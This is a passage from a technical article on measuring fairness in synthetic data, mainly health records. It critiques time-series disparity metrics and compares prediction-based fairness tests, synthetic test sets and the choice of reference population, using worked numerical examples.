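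The layout of the files probably contributed too. In the claims, each half-year has its own column, so shuffling within columns preserves the overall trend from one half-year to the next. In the time-use file, the day of the week is a value in a column, so shuffling separates the sleep times from their days and flattens the weekly pattern.

A high resemblance score can therefore mean that the original dataset had few differences between groups for the generator to reproduce. A quick way to check is to score a heavily shuffled copy of that dataset. If the copy scores as well as the synthetic file, the score isn't evidence that the generator learned anything about the groups.

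### From resemblance to disparity

In their article on fairness, Bhanot and colleagues turned these scores into a fairness metric. To apply it to girls in the autism claims, for example, one first averages the real girls' records at each time point, which gives a single series. One does the same for the synthetic girls and scores how well the two series match. Averaging is necessary because no synthetic girl corresponds to a particular real one. The method allows other summaries, such as counts. The next step is to repeat the calculation for everyone outside the group and compare the two scores:

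time-series disparity = ln(girls' resemblance score ÷ everyone else's resemblance score).

Suppose the real and synthetic series have a correlation of 0.5 for girls and 0.9 for boys. The rescaled correlations are 0.75 and 0.95, their ratio is 0.79, and its natural logarithm is −0.24. With the same cut-offs as for log disparity, this value means girls are "highly under-represented".

Here, "under-represented" means that the synthetic data reproduce the girls' average pattern less well than the boys'. The label is misleading because it doesn't depend on how many girls the file contains. A group can be "under-represented" even if it makes up too much of the file, or "over-represented" even if it is nearly missing.

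The article uses only rescaled correlation and directional symmetry, though it allows other scores. These two don't depend on units, which matters more for a ratio than for a single score. Suppose the typical error is 0.2 hours for one group and 0.1 hours for everyone else. The error scores are 0.83 and 0.91, and their ratio of 0.92 counts as adequate. If the same errors are measured in minutes, they become 12 and 6, the scores become 0.077 and 0.143, and the ratio of 0.54 counts as highly under-represented.

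When a dataset has several variables, the definition allows the analyst to join their series end to end, which can hide errors. Joining the seven diagnoses in the autism claims would give one series of 70 values, and the real and synthetic versions would correlate highly even if the synthetic data only reproduced which diagnoses are common and which are rare. Bhanot and colleagues compared each diagnosis separately in the case study.

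### Seven diagnoses in the autism claims

The synthetic claims data came from earlier work by Yale, Dash and colleagues (2020). *Synthesizing Quality Open Data Assets from Private Health Research Studies* reported that HealthGAN's synthetic data gave results similar to those of two published autism studies, so the generator had succeeded by that standard.

The comparison between groups was less favourable. Bhanot and colleagues calculated the fraction of children with a diagnosis in each half-year, by sex and by race, separately for auditory disorders, developmental delays, gastrointestinal disorders, immune disorders, psychiatric disorders, seizures and sleep disorders.

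Measured by correlation, the synthetic data reproduced the pattern of developmental delays less well for girls than for boys. Asian children were highly under-represented for five of the seven conditions: gastrointestinal, immune and psychiatric disorders, seizures, and sleep disorders. The data reproduced the patterns for boys and White children well. A researcher using the file to study when children are diagnosed with seizures would get a less accurate pattern for Asian children than for White children, however many Asian children the file contained.

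Results for directional symmetry were more mixed. The synthetic data often scored better for White children, while for the other groups it scored better on some diagnoses and worse on others. Bhanot and colleagues conclude that data with several series are harder to reproduce fairly, and that a single result for each group would hide the variation. That is reasonable, but some of the variation may come from the metric.

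### Equal failure counts as fair

Time-series disparity compares groups with each other, so it can't show whether the synthetic data resemble the real data. If the synthetic series are unrelated to the real ones for both girls and boys, both rescaled correlations are 0.5 and the disparity is 0. A developer could remove a disparity by making the data worse for the group with the higher resemblance score. The simple remedy is to publish both scores next to their ratio.

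Unrelated series get a value of 0.5, half the maximum, which is a problem because it makes differences look smaller. Some rescaling is necessary, since correlations can be zero or negative and a logarithm needs a positive number. But if a group's correlation is 0 and everyone else's is 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or 0.83, which isn't low enough for the more serious label. Even when everyone else's series match perfectly, a group gets that label only if its own correlation is below 0.6.

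Correlation and directional symmetry also ignore errors in level and scale. Suppose 2 to 4 percent of the real children in a group have seizures, depending on the period, and the synthetic figure is always half the real one. Both scores would be a perfect 1, even though half the cases are missing. An error score would detect this, and it is better to divide each error by the group's average so that the score doesn't depend on units.

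The choice of score can matter more for some groups than for others. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) reports results for six subgroups of MIMIC-III patients. On most measures, each subgroup's results correlated strongly with those for all patients. But on an error measure that gives extra weight to rare diagnoses, the correlation for patients over 50 was only 0.27. The review suggests that differences in disease prevalence may affect how well synthetic data represent each subgroup.

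### Short series and small groups

Seven daily averages give only six day-to-day steps. If a group's synthetic series matches the direction of four steps and everyone else's matches five, the ratio is exactly 0.80, the cut-off for the more serious label. One more match for the group would raise the ratio to 1, and one fewer would lower it to 0.60. A change on a single day can therefore move a group from adequate to highly under-represented.

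A group with one match fewer than everyone else falls below the 0.9 cut-off unless everyone else has at least ten matches. Each series in the autism claims has ten points, which give nine steps and at most nine matches, so directional symmetry labels a group adequate only if it has exactly as many matches as everyone else.

Ties are uncommon even when a generator treats two groups equally well. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of matching, for girls and boys alike, and the steps are independent. The two groups would then tie 24 percent of the time and each would come out ahead 38 percent of the time, so about five of the seven diagnoses would show a disparity by chance. Real steps aren't independent, since neighbouring steps share a time point, but the calculation shows why a group's mixed results across diagnoses are weak evidence of unfairness. The correlation results for Asian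 children are stronger evidence because they are in the same direction for five diagnoses.

Even a consistent result can come from the size of a group, however. An average over few people jumps about by chance, in both the real and the synthetic data, and these random movements lower the correlation. If the generator is perfect and both files have the same number of people in the group, the expected correlation is roughly

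V ÷ (V + σ²/m),

where V is the variance over time of the group's true average, σ² is the variance between people, and m is the number of people averaged at each time point.

Suppose average sleep varies over the week with a standard deviation of 0.3 hours, and individuals differ from each other with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The expected correlation is 0.996 with 10,000 people a day, but only 0.53 with 50. After rescaling, these become 0.998 and 0.76. Their ratio is 0.77, so the smaller group is classed as "highly under-represented" even though the generator has made no error. The same happens to a group whose true average hardly changes, because V is then small. Asian children are presumably one of the smaller groups in the claims, so their small numbers may explain part of their disadvantage.

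### How to test a disparity against chance

Bhanot and colleagues used statistical tests for log disparity but left the choice of a test for time-series disparity to future work. Such tests were rare in the field. The systematic review *Methods for generating and evaluating synthetic longitudinal patient data* (2023) found 33 studies that assessed how closely synthetic data resembled the original. Of these, 23 looked at resemblance over time, but only one tested the statistical significance of correlation coefficients.

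Later work offers parts of a solution. In *Evaluation metrics for temporal preservation in synthetic longitudinal patient data*, Perkonoja, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) compare the synthetic data's score with the same score calculated for samples of the real data. For example, their synthetic blood-pressure records scored 0.69 for reproducing when patients had measurements, while real samples scored 0.95 against each other. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for long synthetic series, fixes a noise level before comparing generators and expresses each difference as a multiple of it. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) generated five datasets from each model to obtain confidence intervals. They examined subgroups, but by testing a predictive model instead of comparing average curves.

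The bootstrapped baseline from the conference paper could provide the missing test. *Investigating synthetic medical time-series resemblance*, a follow-up, also compares synthetic files with baseline files and finds that resemblance varies between subgroups. A single baseline gives only one value for comparison, but an analyst could draw 1,000 bootstrapped files and calculate the disparity for Asian children in each. The middle 95 percent of those values would be the range expected from chance alone, given the group's size and the length of the series. If the synthetic file's disparity fell outside that range, chance would be a poor explanation. An analyst testing many groups and diagnoses would also need to correct for false alarms, for example with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

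This test would be slightly too strict, because a bootstrapped file keeps the random ups and downs of the source data, which a good generator shouldn't copy exactly. Comparing random halves of the real data would avoid that, but each half has fewer people, so its averages are noisier. For the autism claims, only someone with access to the secure environment could run either test.

### What averaging removes

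A group's average series also contains no individual histories, a problem that a larger sample or a better test wouldn't solve. If we shuffled each half-year's column among the real girls in the autism claims, the fraction with a seizure diagnosis would stay exactly the same in every period, so the girls' resemblance scores would be perfect. But a girl diagnosed with seizures in six consecutive half-years might keep only one of those diagnoses, with the other five spread among different girls.

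Real generators make errors of this kind. Perkonoja and colleagues examined patients' body weight in synthetic intensive-care records from HALO, a generator based on the language model GPT-2. The average and spread of weight at each hour closely matched the real data. But real patients' weights barely changed over 48 hours, while many synthetic patients' weights jumped up and down almost at random.

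The benchmark by Kwon and colleagues suggests that averages at each time point miss much of what can go wrong. Comparing distributions at each time point ranked the generators much as pooled columns did, with a correlation of 0.82, but the average correlation was only 0.46 when they compared changes within each sequence. Time-series disparity measures how a group's average changes from one time point to the next, but not how each person's values change.

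Shuffling can also help detect the loss. Inoue and Yasutake compared each cohort with 200 copies in which they had shuffled every column within each week. All four real cohorts differed clearly from their shuffled copies, but three of the four synthetic cohorts did not, which suggests those three contained little structure beyond the weekly distribution of each column. The check on a synthetic file needs no real data, so a user could run it on one subgroup at a time. Passing would show that the file had some structure, but not that the structure was correct.

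The missing histories are a serious problem for autism research. The size of the claims file matches the cohort in *Clustering of co-occurring conditions in autism spectrum disorder during early childhood* (2019), which had 3,278 children with autism and 279,693 without. If it is the same cohort, children with autism make up about 1 percent of the file, so an error confined to them would barely change the overall averages. Calculating a separate time series for these children would reveal the error.

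Separate averages still wouldn't be enough to repeat the 2019 study, which sorted the children with autism into three clusters by their patterns of diagnoses. One cluster had high rates of most conditions, another had mainly developmental delays, and the largest had low rates throughout. These clusters depend on which diagnoses occur in the same child. Shuffling each column's values among the children with autism would keep every average the same but destroy the clusters, and a child's earlier diagnoses would no longer help a model predict the next one.

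## The case for testing what the data are used for, group by group

Trying a prediction with synthetic records is the most direct way to find out whether they preserve what that prediction depends on. An analyst trains one model on the real records and another on the synthetic ones, tests both on real people, and measures how much less accurate the second model is for each group. On this view, synthetic data are fair if they are about equally useful for every group.

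On this view, inaccurate synthetic data do harm only when someone acts on them, for example when a hospital adopts a risk model that misses more sick patients in one group than in another. Shares and average curves are only indirect evidence of such harm. If a generator gets the marital status of older women wrong, a model that predicts death from age and blood pressure is unaffected. But if the generator gets every column right and weakens the link between blood pressure and death among older women, the model will miss more of the women at risk, even though their share and averages are correct. Testing the model reveals the weakened link and is unaffected by the harmless error in marital status.

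The results are also easier for a hospital to act on. Learning that a model finds 70 percent of deaths among older women instead of 80 percent is more useful than learning that the log disparity is −0.11.

### Equal losses, not equal accuracy

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, turn this view into a definition. The user chooses a use f, such as training a classifier, and a utility measure u, such as the classifier's accuracy. Write R for the source data, S for the synthetic data and T(g) for real test records from group g. The group's loss is

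loss(g) = u(f(R), T(g)) − u(f(S), T(g)),

and the generator is fair if, for every pair of groups g and h,

|loss(g) − loss(h)| ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance that the user sets. The name "disparate impact" comes from the same legal idea as the 80 percent rule, but this measure is a difference between losses and has no standard cut-off.

A common utility measure for classifiers is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

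Suppose a model trained on real records has an AUROC of 0.90 for White patients and 0.84 for Black patients, and a model trained on synthetic records has 0.87 and 0.81. Both groups lose 0.03, so the synthetic data pass at a tolerance of 0.05, although the model still works less well for Black patients. If another synthetic file produced a model with an AUROC of 0.84 for both groups, White patients would lose 0.06 and Black patients nothing. That file would fail, even though its model works equally well for both groups.

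That may look perverse, but the definition judges the generator, not the model or the source data. It assumes that the source data are sound and asks whether replacing them hurts some groups more than others. A generator that learned the real distribution exactly would pass, apart from chance variation. Andrey and colleagues advise anyone who wants equal accuracy to use a training method designed for it. (Generators built to remove bias have a different aim.)

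Equal losses can still be large, so, as with time-series disparity, a publisher should report each group's result and not just the comparison.

The definition counts resemblance to the real data, as well as prediction, as a kind of usefulness. An analyst can leave the data as they are and let u measure how far each group's synthetic distribution is from its real one. One such measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. In the invented diabetes example, the minority's real rate is 30 percent and its synthetic rate is 10 percent, so the distance for that column is (0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20. The majority's distance is 0.

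### Why one group loses more than another

Andrey and colleagues studied generators that describe a table with a graph. These generators link some of the columns, measure how the linked columns vary together, and infer every other relationship from those measurements. They can work less well for one group than another for several reasons.

The model may be too simple for one group's patterns. For example, a generator called MST, for maximum spanning tree, uses only relationships between pairs of columns. It can describe men's risk of a disease if that risk depends only on age, but not women's risk if that depends on a particular combination of age and smoking.

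A small group also gives the generator less data to learn from. An observed rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points in a sample of 500 people and about 0.5 points in a sample of 9,500.

Even a sufficiently flexible generator can choose the wrong links. Many generators add links one at a time, starting with the most informative. A link that matters only in a group with 5 percent of the records adds little to the overall score, so the generator may leave it out.

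Differential privacy adds random noise, which usually does more damage to small groups. An error of 10 patients changes a count of 50 by 20 percent but a count of 950 by about 1 percent. The effect depends on the generator, however, and Andrey and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise sometimes had the opposite effect.

To separate these causes, they invented populations with known distributions. Each had six yes-or-no columns, one of which marked group membership. They drew ten populations with two equally large groups, then made three altered versions of each. One version reduced a group's share to 10 percent, another gave that group a more complex pattern, and a third did both. From every version they drew 40,000 records, fitted the generators, and compared the two groups' total variation distances.

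Without strong privacy protection, every generator described the group worse when it made up 10 percent of the population. PrivBayes was almost perfect, with a gap of no more than 0.01 in any population, but it always described the minority worse. When the groups were the same size, a difference in complexity alone could cause a gap. MST rarely described either group better in the original populations, but it nearly always described the simpler group better in the more complex versions.

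The disadvantages of being a small group and having a complex pattern also added up. AIM, a more flexible generator run without privacy noise, handled the complex pattern when the groups were equally large. But when the complex group was also small, the gap was wider than for a small group with a simple pattern. Andrey and colleagues think AIM chose links that suited the majority and were too simple for the minority.

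In differential privacy, a smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger protection but adds more noise. At ε = 1, AIM began to disadvantage the complex group even when the groups were equally large, but PrivBayes did not. Noise made no visible difference to MST, probably because MST's simplicity already caused most of the error.

One possible remedy is to fit a separate model to each group, with links that suit that group, and combine the output in the right proportions. The privacy guarantee still holds because each person belongs to only one group, so their record affects only one model. (Measuring the group sizes uses a small part of the privacy budget, 1 percent in these experiments.) However, each model learns from fewer records and must estimate on its own even the patterns that all groups share. In the invented populations, separate models generally narrowed the gaps, but under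 strong privacy protection they were less accurate overall and put small groups at a disadvantage.

### The census experiment

Andrey and colleagues then used nearly 490,000 records from the five most populous states in the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. The records covered white men, white women, Black men and Black women, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The task was to predict which of two income levels a person had.

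They randomly split the records ten times, using 80 percent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. Every generator produced 500,000 synthetic records from each training set. They trained one classifier on real records and another on synthetic records, tested both on the real test set, and averaged the results over the ten splits. They also measured distribution error, which is the total variation distance averaged over all pairs of columns.

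Every generator represented Black people less accurately than white people. Predictive accuracy followed a different pattern, most clearly for MST without privacy noise. The figures below are multiplied by 100, so a fall in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.79 appears as a loss of 8.

| Group | Distribution error, one model for all | Distribution error, one model per group | AUROC loss, one model for all | AUROC loss, one model per group |
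|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 7.55 | 4.81 | 7.94 | 7.29 |
| White women | 6.94 | 5.00 | 10.36 | 12.69 |
| Black men | 16.04 | 6.91 | 8.02 | 16.17 |
| Black women | 16.39 | 6.32 | 9.93 | 11.43 |

With one model for everyone, white women have the smallest distribution error but the largest loss of predictive accuracy. Black men have more than twice the distribution error of white women, but their loss of accuracy is 2.3 points smaller.

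Fitting a separate model to each group, instead of one model to all groups, cuts Black men's distribution error from 16.04 to 6.91 but raises their predictive loss from 8.02 to 16.17. A classifier trained on real records ranks a random Black man with the higher income level above one with the lower level 87 percent of the time. This falls to 79 percent when the classifier is trained on synthetic records from the single model, and to 71 percent on those from the separate models.

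The effect on fairness also depends on the measure. Separate models narrow the gap in distribution error between the best- and worst-described groups from 9.45 to 2.10 points, but they widen the gap in predictive loss from 2.42 to 8.88 points. Someone who used only one of these measures would recommend or reject separate models depending on which one they chose.

A likely explanation is that the separate models mostly improved aspects of the data that matter little for predicting income. For Black men, the average error in single columns fell from 9.18 to 0.85, so much of the improvement came from getting each column right on its own. But predicting income depends on how the other columns relate to it. The census table has ten columns besides sex and race, which make 45 pairs. If income is one of the ten, only nine pairs include it, so the average error across pairs is a poor measure of the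 relationships the classifier needs. A tree that connects ten columns has nine links, and few of them may involve income. Andrey and colleagues suggest that separate models miss some information that a model of the whole population captures better, but they didn't test this.

AIM shows that the two measures can also improve together. These are its results at ε = 100, which is very weak privacy protection:

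| Group | Distribution error, one model for all | Distribution error, one model per group | AUROC loss, one model for all | AUROC loss, one model per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.70 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| White women | 3.08 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| Black men | 11.04 | 2.92 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Black women | 11.11 | 2.63 | 1.40 | 0.49 |

Separate models help every group on both measures, and at ε = 10 as well. Without privacy noise, they still reduce everyone's distribution error, but white women and Black men lose slightly more predictive accuracy (1.18 points instead of 1.08, and 1.41 instead of 1.34). At ε = 1, no group's predictive loss improves, and Black women's rises from 1.91 to 2.71. So an analyst can't assume that separate models will help, even with the same generator and data.

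The choice of generator mattered more than the choice between one model and several. The largest loss for any group with AIM, 2.71 points, was well below the smallest loss for any group with MST, 7.29 points. A buyer who compared only the gaps between groups could overlook this difference between generators.

The choice of utility measure can also change the result for a single task. When MST without noise uses separate models, Black women's AUROC loss rises from 9.93 to 11.43 points, but their loss of accuracy (the percentage of correct predictions) falls from 12.01 to 6.32. AUROC depends on how the classifier ranks people, while accuracy depends on which side of a fixed threshold it places them. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the user needs a ranking or a yes-or-no answer.

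These results come from one survey, one prediction task and one family of generators. They don't show how often other generators, such as GANs, have the same problem. Andrey and colleagues expect the causes to be harder to identify in those generators. But one clear case is enough to show that a smaller distribution error doesn't guarantee a more useful file.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

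Much of the earlier research tested whether a model trained on synthetic data treats groups equally, without subtracting the performance of a model trained on real data. The usual measures are based on the true positive rate, which is the fraction of people with a condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate, which is the same fraction among people without the condition.

- **Equal opportunity difference** is one group's true positive rate minus the other's.
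- **Average odds difference** is the average of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates.
- **Equalized odds difference** is the larger of those two differences, ignoring their signs.

Suppose a model flags 80 percent of sick women and 70 percent of sick men, and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women and 20 percent of healthy men. The equal opportunity difference and the equalized odds difference are both 0.10, but the average odds difference is 0 because the differences of 0.10 and −0.10 cancel. The average odds difference can thus be 0 even when a model works better for women among both the sick and the healthy.

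Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, applied these measures to two health datasets. One contained medical examinations, with sex as the protected attribute and cardiovascular disease as the outcome. The other was the MIMIC-III extract, with race as the protected attribute and death within 30 days as the outcome. They split the real records at random ten times, using 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. Each time, they fitted HealthGAN to the training records and generated 100,000 synthetic records. They then trained one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the real training records and another on the synthetic records, and tested both on the real test records.

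In the cardiovascular data, the model trained on real records had an average equal opportunity difference close to 0. Training on synthetic records moved it further from 0 and reduced accuracy. In the intensive-care data, the model trained on real records favoured White patients over Black patients. Training on synthetic records reduced this difference in almost every run, but in some runs the model favoured Black patients instead. Both changes in fairness were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.007, but these probably overstate the certainty because the ten splits reuse the same records.

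Comparing the groups' shares in the real and synthetic data would not have predicted these results. Women's share of the cardiovascular records barely changed, from 65.0 percent in the real data to 65.5 percent in the synthetic data, yet fairness between the sexes got worse. Black patients' share of the intensive-care records fell by a third, from 9.9 to 6.5 percent, but the model became fairer by this measure. Two datasets can't establish a general rule, but they show that closely matching the groups' shares doesn't guarantee fair predictions.

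Bhanot and colleagues count the improvement in the intensive-care data as a fault too, because they want synthetic data to reproduce the unfairness of the real data so that researchers can study it. Someone who used the synthetic records to find out whether a real model would favour White patients might wrongly conclude that it wouldn't.

The same problem affects attempts to reduce unfairness. For race, all four methods tested significantly reduced the equalized odds difference of models trained on real records, but none did so for models trained on synthetic records. A developer who tested a method only on synthetic data could therefore reject one that would have worked on real records.

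A useless model can also look fair. In *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) generated private versions of a census dataset used to predict high incomes. A model trained on the real data had an equal opportunity difference of 0.173 between men and women. With synthetic data from one GAN, the difference was exactly 0, because the model predicted that almost nobody had a high income. In the real data, 30 percent of men and 11 percent of women had high incomes, while in the GAN's data about 6 percent of each sex did. Reporting the true positive rate for each sex would have exposed the problem.

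People who receive synthetic data can correct some of the unfairness in the models they train. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared corrections applied before, during and after training on private synthetic versions of four datasets. Privacy noise alone could make models less accurate and less fair, and the corrections reversed part of the damage. Adjusting a trained model's predictions gave the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. Giving training records different weights also made models fairer, but often less accurate. The corrections don't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as they use only the synthetic data.

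### Synthetic people as a test set

Synthetic data can also be used to test a model trained on data from real people. This is attractive for small groups because a hospital may have only a few dozen test patients from such a group, too few for a reliable score, while a generator can supply thousands of synthetic patients.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this idea in the intensive-care study for which they generated five datasets per model. They divided patients from MIMIC-III and another American intensive-care database, eICU, into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each subgroup, they treated 80 percent of a set of real records as the reference. They then compared how well the other 20 percent and a large synthetic sample estimated a model's AUROC on that reference.

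For predictions of death in MIMIC-III, the average error was 0.142 with the small real samples and 0.081 with synthetic patients from the best generator. In eICU, the errors were 0.075 and 0.050. The synthetic estimate was closer in 72 to 84 percent of subgroups, depending on the database and the task. However, the comparison favours the synthetic patients because the reference records were among those used to train the generator, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for new patients.

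The study also found that synthetic data suitable for training may be less suitable for testing. In eICU, replacing real training records with records generated by TimeDiff lowered a mortality model's AUROC by only 0.003. Replacing the real test records changed the measured AUROC by 0.019, about six times as much. A model can adapt to small oddities in the data while it is being trained, but no longer can when it is tested.

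Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, found limits to the method when they applied it to chest scans. They compared a small real test set with synthetic scans for testing a classifier that detects COVID-19. They scored the classifier by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and true diagnoses on a scale from −1 to 1. In subgroups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the average error was 0.081 with synthetic scans and 0.183 with real ones. In larger subgroups, it was 0.178 with synthetic scans and 0.070 with real ones. Here too, some of the reference images came from the generator's training data.

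The best evidence comes from *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), a chest X-ray study that kept its reference images out of the training of both the generator and the classifier. Synthetic images gave more accurate AUROC estimates than the small real test set for the nine rarest combinations of age, sex and race (average error 0.023 versus 0.074), but less accurate estimates for the nine most common (0.038 versus 0.010). For Asian women aged 60 to 80, for example, the AUROC was 0.783 on the 211 real reference images, 0.777 on the synthetic images and 0.878 on the 51 real test images. These figures are for a single classifier, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another.

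The reversal between small and large groups makes sense because a real test set's error comes mainly from chance and shrinks as the set grows. Some of a synthetic test set's error comes from the generator, and generating more records doesn't reduce that part. Narrow confidence intervals from synthetic data can therefore be misleading. With 100 times as many synthetic patients, the interval becomes about a tenth as wide, but it may be centered on the wrong value.

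Face recognition offers an example of error that comes from the generator. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, created 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and tested eight recognition systems on their pictures. In simulated security-camera images, the systems wrongly matched different people two to three times as often as average when the faces were South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean, and almost never when they were European. Tests on real faces broadly confirmed the order of the groups, but the size of the differences depended on the image generator. Using a second generator roughly halved the group differences in how much the systems overstated the strength of a match.

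Part of the reason was that the generators made faces within some groups too similar. With one generator, Geradts had to discard 70 percent of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European ones. Similar faces are harder to tell apart, so some of the errors in such a test come from the generator rather than the recognition system. Synthetic faces can show which groups a system serves badly, but they don't reliably measure how much worse it performs for those groups.

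Other studies report good agreement between tests on synthetic and real data, though not always good enough. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, found similar patterns in the true positive rates of three skin cancer classifiers on real and generated images. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures calculated on synthetic and real data differed by less than 0.1 on average. An error below 0.1 can still change whether a model counts as fair. Bhanot and colleagues count a model as fair if its equal opportunity difference is between −0.1 and 0.1, so an error of 0.09 could make an unfair difference of 0.15 appear to be a fair 0.06.

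Some generators produce much larger errors. In the census data of Pereira and colleagues, a model had an AUROC of 0.880 on one GAN's synthetic test set but only 0.667 on real people. PrivBayes erred in the other direction, with 0.544 instead of 0.846. In both cases, the same generator had also produced the training data. Before relying on a synthetic test set, an analyst should compare its results with those from real data in at least some large groups, although agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement in small ones.

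### Data released for general use

This approach depends on knowing how people will use the data, and a publisher who releases a synthetic file to the public doesn't know that. One researcher may predict deaths from it, another may estimate the cost of treatment, and a teacher may show students what hospital records look like. Testing one use may reveal little about the others. A publisher could also try several tasks and report only the one that makes the file look fair. Measures of shares and average curves seem better suited to general release because they don't require a choice of task.

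Andrey and colleagues accept that their definition may seem to contradict the selling point of synthetic data, that one file can serve every purpose. They reply that different uses depend on different properties of the data. A generator's error in a column unrelated to the outcome may have little or no effect on a predictive model, but the same error might make the records look unrealistic, or even prejudiced, to a person reading them. They conclude that the measure and the tolerance should depend on the planned use and the harm it could cause.

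A measure that isn't tied to a task still gives some errors more weight than others, so a single verdict based on it depends on those weights. For example, an average over pairs of columns gives a pair that nobody will analyse the same weight as a pair that a doctor relies on. But knowing this doesn't tell a publisher which uses to test. The practical course is to test several likely uses, publish every group's loss for each, and state that other uses remain untested.

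The publisher will usually have to run this test, because it requires real records that outsiders can't obtain. For small groups, even the publisher may have too few records. If an AUROC estimated from 51 real X-rays can be almost 0.1 too high, it can't reliably show whether a group's AUROC fell by 0.02.

Prediction tests also leave some harms undetected. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents a generator designed to produce fairer training data, warns that a synthetic dataset can lead to a fairer classifier and still misrepresent groups in its individual columns. Statistical estimates need their own checks. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes research in which standard methods gave biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals when applied to synthetic data as if the data were real. These methods account for random variation from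 sampling but not for the generator's errors. A synthetic dataset could therefore train an excellent classifier for Black patients and still give a misleading estimate of how many of them have diabetes.

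## Which reference to use: the source data, the population served or equal outcomes

A synthetic file can match its source perfectly and still serve some people badly, because the source may leave them out or may record the results of discrimination. The right reference depends on the file's purpose. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, treat this as a choice of target distribution. Here P is the distribution the source data were drawn from, P′ is the distribution in the population where someone will use the results, and Q is the distribution of the synthetic records. A publisher can aim for Q ≈ P, for Q ≈ P′, or for a Q that stays as close as possible to P while meeting a fairness condition.

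People who want Q ≈ P see a synthetic file as a stand-in for records they can't obtain. A researcher who wants to repeat a published analysis, or to study how a hospital treated Black patients, needs the original patterns, including their flaws. Bhanot and colleagues take this position, and Andrey and colleagues also define losses relative to the source.

Others care most about the people the results will apply to, as Qi and colleagues did for clinical trials. Transport planners normally do the same when they turn a small travel survey into an artificial population. *SemaPop* (2026), which presents a generator for such populations, states that the aim is realistic individuals and correct population-level patterns rather than a replica of the survey sample.

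The argument for correcting the data is that past discrimination can affect a whole population, so matching that population more closely doesn't help. In an example from Abdel-Azim and colleagues, a model trained on records of unequal lending can learn the inequality and repeat it. Whoever generates synthetic data can try to remove the link between the protected attribute and the outcome before anyone trains a model.

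### One file, two log disparities

Suppose a subgroup makes up 8 percent of the source data, 8 percent of the synthetic data and 20 percent of the population served. Its odds are 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.087 in both files and 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 in the population. The log disparities are

against the source: ln(0.087 ÷ 0.087) = 0

against the population: ln(0.087 ÷ 0.25) = −1.06.

The file matches the source data exactly, but the group's odds of appearing in it are about a third of its odds in the population. No file can have a log disparity of 0 against both references, because the group's share differs between them. If the publisher raises the group's synthetic share to 20 percent, the log disparity becomes 0 against the population and 1.06 against the source, which counts as highly over-represented.

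Weighting the subgroup's records or generating more of them would correct its share, but neither adds information about the subgroup. If 80 of the source's 1,000 records describe members of the subgroup, and 30 percent of those 80 people have a disease, the estimated disease rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An analyst who generates 2,000 synthetic members and treats them as real will get a standard error of 1 point, although the estimate still rests on 80 people. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) argues for this reason that boosting a sample with synthetic records doesn't work for statistical inference.

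Correcting a subgroup's share can make an estimate worse. The adjustment assumes that the subgroup's members in the source resemble those in the population, which may be false for patients at a specialist hospital. Suppose the subgroup makes up 8 percent of the source and 20 percent of the population. Its death rate is 30 percent in the source but 15 percent in the population, while everyone else's is 10 percent in both. The population's overall death rate is then 11 percent. The unadjusted file gives 11.6 percent, because the errors from the subgroup's high death rate and low share nearly cancel. Raising its share to 20 percent corrects only the second error and gives 14 percent.

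Population figures are also often incomplete. A census table may give the share of women and the share of people over 65, but not the share of women over 65. If both shares are 50 percent, women over 65 could make up anything from 0 to 50 percent of the population. *Enhancing Diversity and Feasibility* (2026) notes that reweighting a survey to match such totals may fail to capture how attributes combine. If the full table is known, a publisher can build the synthetic population to fit it. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) illustrates this with 100,000 artificial people. The shares for all 16 combinations of age and location are exact, with no sampling error.

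European law tends to favour the population served as the reference. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used for a high-risk system to have statistical properties that suit the people it will be used on. A 2026 amendment, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data.

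### How a generator removes a disparity

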